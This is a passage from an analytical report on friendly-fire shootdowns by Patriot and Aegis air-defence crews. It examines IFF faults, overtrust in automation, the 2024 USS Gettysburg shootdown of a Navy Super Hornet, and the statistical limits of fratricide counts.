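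The manual also warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells officers to send aircraft to look at a contact that doesn't reply. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". That rule doesn't follow from the warning, because an officer who doubts the equipment has less reason to read anything into a missing reply. It would have made a Tornado with a dead transponder a target too.

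### Mission, crew and threat

Several differences between the services could produce the same contrast even if their training had been identical. Montgomery sets out most of them.

| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Main task in 2003 | Stopping ballistic missiles | Defence against aircraft, missiles, ships and submarines |
| Where it operates | A fixed site, in a war | At sea in all directions, mostly in peacetime |
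| Who judges the track | A crew of three, often led by a lieutenant | An air defence team of about eleven |
| Who normally decides to fire | The battery's crew or its headquarters | The captain |
| Cost of a mistaken launch | Friendly aircrew killed | Possibly a clash with a country at peace |

An organisation facing the conditions in the left-hand column would have good reason to use automatic fire more often than one facing those in the right-hand column. Time pressure alone doesn't distinguish the two, because a fast missile flying low over the sea gives a ship even less time than a Patriot crew had. But a ship on patrol seldom meets such a missile, and its larger team can spare people to examine a doubtful track.

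In the Army too, threats and orders were enough to change how cautiously crews operated. In 1991 the Scud threat led the Army to run Patriot in automatic mode. In 2003 the Air Force's ban on firing without approval made crews more cautious again within days, with no change in training.

This weakens the Georgetown argument less than it might seem to, because Kahn and colleagues count doctrine and procedures, as well as training, among the things that shape bias. Writing rules for heavy missile attack and then fighting in skies full of friendly jets is an organisational mistake. But the comparison can't show that the Navy taught its crews better judgment about when to rely on a computer. Testing that would mean giving Army and Navy crews the same ambiguous tracks and time limit, with the computer wrong about some of the tracks.

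The most direct evidence so far about how well Navy operators understand their system is the distrust that Montgomery reports. The operators apparently had much the same gap in their knowledge that worried the Patriot soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed, and dealt with it by keeping the computer from firing.

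## What combat has shown, 2023 to 2026

In late 2023 Navy crews began facing the kind of attack Montgomery had imagined in 2019. Houthi forces in Yemen, backed by Iran, fired drones and missiles at ships in and around the Red Sea, and crews had to shoot quickly in airspace that their own jets were also using. It is unclear how often captains let Aegis fire on its own.

### Two years of attacks in the Red Sea

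By December 2024 Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times, according to a chart in a Navy investigation that Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes. A year later, a Navy officer told reporters that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in sustained combat, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. These figures don't give a rate of mistakes because they don't include how many times crews fired or how many friendly aircraft they tracked and correctly left alone.

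The launch sites were close, which left little time to respond. According to Forces News, commanders control the risk to friendly aircraft through weapon control states. Under Weapons Hold, a crew may fire only in self-defence or on orders. Under Weapons Free, it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly, including a friendly jet that can't identify itself. A returning aircrew can radio the carrier, which can order the escorting ships into a more restrictive state.

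Admiral Jim Kilby, the Navy's second most senior officer, said two years of combat had demonstrated the fleet's effectiveness, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). He credited the sailors' adaptability and professionalism, and said the Navy should keep investing in its people. He did not cite any particular course or compare crews with different training. Engineers and analysts also deserve some of the credit for helping Aegis operators adjust their radars to Red Sea conditions during the fighting, according to Janes.

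### A cruiser that barely knew its strike group

In the worst known mistake of the campaign, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F Super Hornet from the carrier USS Harry S. Truman early on 22 December 2024. Gettysburg belongs to the same class as Vincennes. It was the first of that class to complete a deep modernisation, which included an upgraded air defence suite, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. Its captain, Justin Hodges, was in charge of air defence for the strike group.

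The Navy released its 152-page command investigation on 4 December 2025 with many of the conclusions blacked out. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw it, concluded that the shootdown was avoidable, and his investigators traced part of the cause to the months before it. The strike group had planned a ten-day exercise at sea but cut it to two days because the East Coast had too few refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). A strike group official told investigators that the group had worked through a list of tasks without a chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

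Gettysburg spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the strike group. It reached the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the group launched its first strikes on Yemen, and took no part in planning them. Sailors in its combat information center did not understand when the jets would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond.

### From the strike to the cease-fire

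The strikes began around 5 p.m. on 21 December. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. the group lost Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share tracks and friendly aircraft report their own position and identity. The Houthis answered sooner than the crew expected. The group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, a US official told The War Zone (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*). Commanders switched some jets from the strike to defending the ships. The change surprised Hodges, who called his superiors to object.

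As the defending jets headed back, the watch in Gettysburg's combat information center was changing. The ship's helicopter was landing, so the crew had to reduce the coverage of Gettysburg's main radar until shortly before the first launch. The ship's IFF equipment and the radar on the E-2D surveillance aircraft were both malfunctioning. Sailors on the ship thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed. When two Super Hornets appeared on their screens as "unknown", the team took them for cruise missiles.

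At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, already 22 December in the Red Sea, Gettysburg fired an SM-2 anti-aircraft missile at the first jet, which had been refuelling others. The jet's crew thought the missile was aimed at a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and both survived.

About a minute later Gettysburg fired at a second jet, whose crew had just seen the first explosion. The pilot used his afterburners. The crew considered ejecting but waited as the missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

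A military lawyer on the strike group staff noticed friendly symbols on what the group had taken for a missile. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain, who ran the watch for the strike group's admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Investigators also thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). He would have had about a minute to do it. A cease-fire order after five minutes could protect only the third jet, so a check needed to come before the first launch.

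### What an "unknown" symbol was worth

Gettysburg's equipment had been unreliable for weeks. Link 16 had dropped out repeatedly. The IFF display sometimes showed stale data, failed to show replies in Mode 5 (the current military code), or failed to match replies with tracks from the network that combines the group's radar data. The crew did not properly report these failures up the chain of command, and the strike group did little to address the IFF problems. The Washington Times (2025) reports that sailors on the new watch did not know IFF was faulty. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with the faults it describes.

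An invented example shows how much this mattered. Suppose eight friendly jets and two missiles are approaching, and missiles never answer IFF. If the equipment works and misses only 2% of friendly jets, the crew should expect an average of 0.16 silent jets and two silent missiles, so about 93% of the unknown tracks would be missiles. If a fault hides half of the friendly replies, the crew should expect four silent jets, and only 33% of the unknown tracks would be missiles. A crew that believes every jet has landed will assume that all the unknown tracks are missiles, whether or not its equipment works.

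The Gettysburg team wrongly thought that IFF was working and that no friendly jets were still in the air, and the symbol on the screen showed neither mistake. Even a 33% chance that the contact was a missile might justify firing, because a cruise missile could kill many more people on a ship than an SM-2 kills in a jet. But that much doubt also makes a few seconds of checking much more valuable, and investigators thought the crew had the time and information to check.

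Kevin Eyer, a retired officer who commanded three Aegis cruisers, made a more serious allegation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, published before the Navy released its report. He wrote that Aegis automatically challenges a target before any launch and will not fire if it returns a valid Mode 5 reply. On his account, the Navy had rushed out a version of the ship's software with faults that it did not disclose to the crew, and IFF replies, reports of radar emissions, and the identity messages that aircraft send over Link 16 got stuck in it.

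If he is right, the lockout could not protect a jet whose reply never reached the computer. A crew would also have had good reason to misread the missing reply, because three sources that seem independent would have failed for the same reason. The Navy has since confirmed part of this account. An officer told reporters that the IFF fault affected ships beyond the cruisers and that the Navy had found software problems in Aegis that put crews at risk. The Navy has not publicly confirmed that it withheld known faults from Gettysburg.

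### Nobody pressed the doubt

Investigators concluded that sailors and officers across the strike group could have prevented the shootdown but failed to give "forceful backup", the Navy's term for telling a colleague or superior that he is making a mistake and persisting until he responds. Eyer gave three examples, also unconfirmed, of people who had evidence that the jet was friendly but did not change the decision. He wrote that one operator on Gettysburg had received a valid IFF reply from the jet. Another recognised its radar emissions but reported them by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier said over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not repeat it forcefully enough.

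One purpose of the Navy's teamwork research in the 1990s was to teach crews to speak up. The investigators wrote that the strike group's crews had been "trained on, and certified" in forceful backup, but the crews failed to use it on a night when they were tired or distracted and hardly knew the people on the other ships. The investigators mention physiological and psychological factors without settling how much they mattered. One failure can't show that the training was useless, but certification evidently didn't guarantee that crews would use forceful backup, just as it hadn't guaranteed good judgment in Patriot crews in 2003.

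### The captain's decision and the Navy's remedies

The investigators put most of the blame on Hodges. They found that he had "low situational awareness", that his team could not help him regain it, and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the strike group's total risk, given its proficiency and the state of its equipment.

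Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Marine Corps Times reports that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times reports that he left after a standard two-year tour. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* cites a senior official who said that the Navy's measures against those involved ranged from withdrawing a sailor's watch qualification to procedures under military law, but who declined to give the results. As with the withdrawn censure of 1988, officers on other ships can't tell from the outcome which failures the Navy punished.

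The remedies are more concrete than those of 1988:

- The Navy has spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies.
- The Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center is leading 15 changes to combat training.
- Hakimzadeh recommended sending the report to dozens of units so that they could change their practices.
- A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is meant to put lessons from mishaps into training.

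The $55 million is the only item with a figure that outsiders can follow. The Navy has not published what the 15 training changes are, and there is no public evidence yet on whether any of them works. As far as their published descriptions show, none of the changes addresses the schedule that kept Gettysburg away from its strike group. An official said 18,000 posts at sea were unfilled, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, and a short-handed crew has fewer sailors to notice a mistake.

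### 1988 and 2024 compared

| Possible cause | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IFF equipment | The indicator stayed on the airfield and probably picked up another aircraft's reply | Faults hid friendly replies, and the new watch did not know |
| Ship's computer | Recorded the airliner's climb and civil code correctly | Showed friendly jets as "unknown", though other data pointed to friends |
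| Expectation | An F-14 attack | More cruise missiles, with all friendly jets already aboard |
| Checks inside the crew | Officers accepted a false report of a descent | People with correct information did not press it |
| Assumption about unidentified tracks | Tracks from Iran assumed hostile | Anything not identified as friendly open to attack, according to Eyer |
| Training | Fogarty found the crew adequately trained | Too little training with the strike group, and poor proficiency |
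| Captain's decision | Fogarty recommended no discipline | "Neither reasonable nor prudent" |

Both crews expected an attack, had a weak second check, and worked under rules that put the burden of proof on the aircraft. But Captain Rogers would have had a better picture if he had relied on his ship's computer alone, while Captain Hodges's computer was missing the replies that would have cleared the jets.

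The closer match is the Tornado in 2003, another returning jet that an isolated crew took for a missile when it did not reply to IFF. That Patriot battery lacked data links. Gettysburg had been modernised and had the links and the people, but its crew was nearly as isolated because the links were faulty and the crew did not know the plan.

Overtrust in automation was one of the causes, in the sense that people relied on faulty IFF. Breaking Defense reports that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Marine Corps Times quotes their finding of "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

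But the computer left the tracks unidentified, and there is no sign that the crew was deferring to it when they judged the jets to be missiles. They took the absence of IFF replies as proof that no friendly aircraft were there. They also neglected "multiple data points" that suggested friendly aircraft, so they failed to use good information as much as they trusted bad information. A crew warned in general terms against trusting computers might have made the same mistake. This crew needed to hear at the change of watch that IFF was faulty, and to know that jets were still due home.

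### Patriot's record since 2003

No US Patriot crew is publicly known to have shot down a friendly aircraft since April 2003. The later incidents Hawley described took place in operational tests. No such loss is publicly known from the 2026 war with Iran either, but that finding is tentative because the war is recent. Public accounts might also omit cases in which a crew fired at a friendly aircraft and missed.

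The best-known fratricide of that war was the loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026. Press reports attribute it to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, and CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) also cites sources who called it Kuwaiti friendly fire. An allied pilot's error is not evidence for or against the US Army's reforms to Patriot crew training.

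### How little the counts prove

Patriot's 18% fratricide rate in 2003 comes from only eleven engagements, two of them fratricides. The 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 2% to 52%, so even the starting point for comparison is uncertain.

A clean record afterwards can only put an upper limit on the fratricide rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n engagements without a fratricide is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, which is close to 3/n for more than about 20 engagements. The last column below gives the chance that both fratricides would fall among the first 11 engagements by luck if nothing had changed after 2003. That chance is (11 × 10) ÷ ((11 + n) × (10 + n)).

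| Later engagements, all clean | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of this pattern if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.1% |

The Army would need about 37 clean engagements to bring the last figure below the usual 5% threshold. It has not published a full count of engagements by its Patriot crews since 2003. A few hundred clean engagements would be strong evidence that something had changed, if the later engagements were like the earlier ones.

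It is better to measure the shootdown rate per friendly sortie than per engagement, because the number of engagements depends mostly on the enemy. In 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, with an interval from roughly one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. By the same test as before, the Army would need about 142,000 sorties without a friendly shootdown, in airspace as risky as Iraq's, to show an improvement.

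Using 2003 as the baseline also biases the comparison. The Army reformed because it had just had two fratricides, and a period chosen because it was bad will usually look worse than whatever follows. And a clean record doesn't necessarily reflect good training, as the 1991 Gulf War showed.

The Navy's counts are no easier to interpret. If each of the roughly 200 Houthi attempts led to one engagement, which is only a guess, and the two shots at friendly jets count as one mistake, the error rate would be about 0.5%, with an interval from about 0.01% to 2.8%. Treating the shots as one mistake is fairer because the ship fired both within about a minute, based on the same false picture. The 36 years between Vincennes and Gettysburg are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem, because Aegis ships seldom had to fire at aircraft or missiles in combat during most of that time.

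### Other reasons the record might improve

Even if Patriot's fratricide rate has fallen, crew training is only one possible explanation, and probably not the main one, since DOT&E still judged the training inadequate in 2017.

A simpler explanation is that the Air Force still controlled firing that year. A crew that must ask permission to fire can be wrong about a track without killing anyone, and its mistakes would show up as refused requests, which nobody publishes.

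IFF has also improved, with Mode 5 replacing the Mode 4 that performed badly in Iraq. A friendly reply that reaches the crew protects a jet even if the crew's training is no better than before. The Gettysburg case shows that this protection fails when the reply doesn't get through and the crew doesn't know it.

The number of friendly aircraft in the airspace may matter most to whether a crew shoots one down. Qatar had closed its airspace before Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid air base in June 2025, and US Patriot crews helped defend the base. With few friendly aircraft to hit, a crew would probably have avoided hitting one whether it trusted the computer completely or checked every track.
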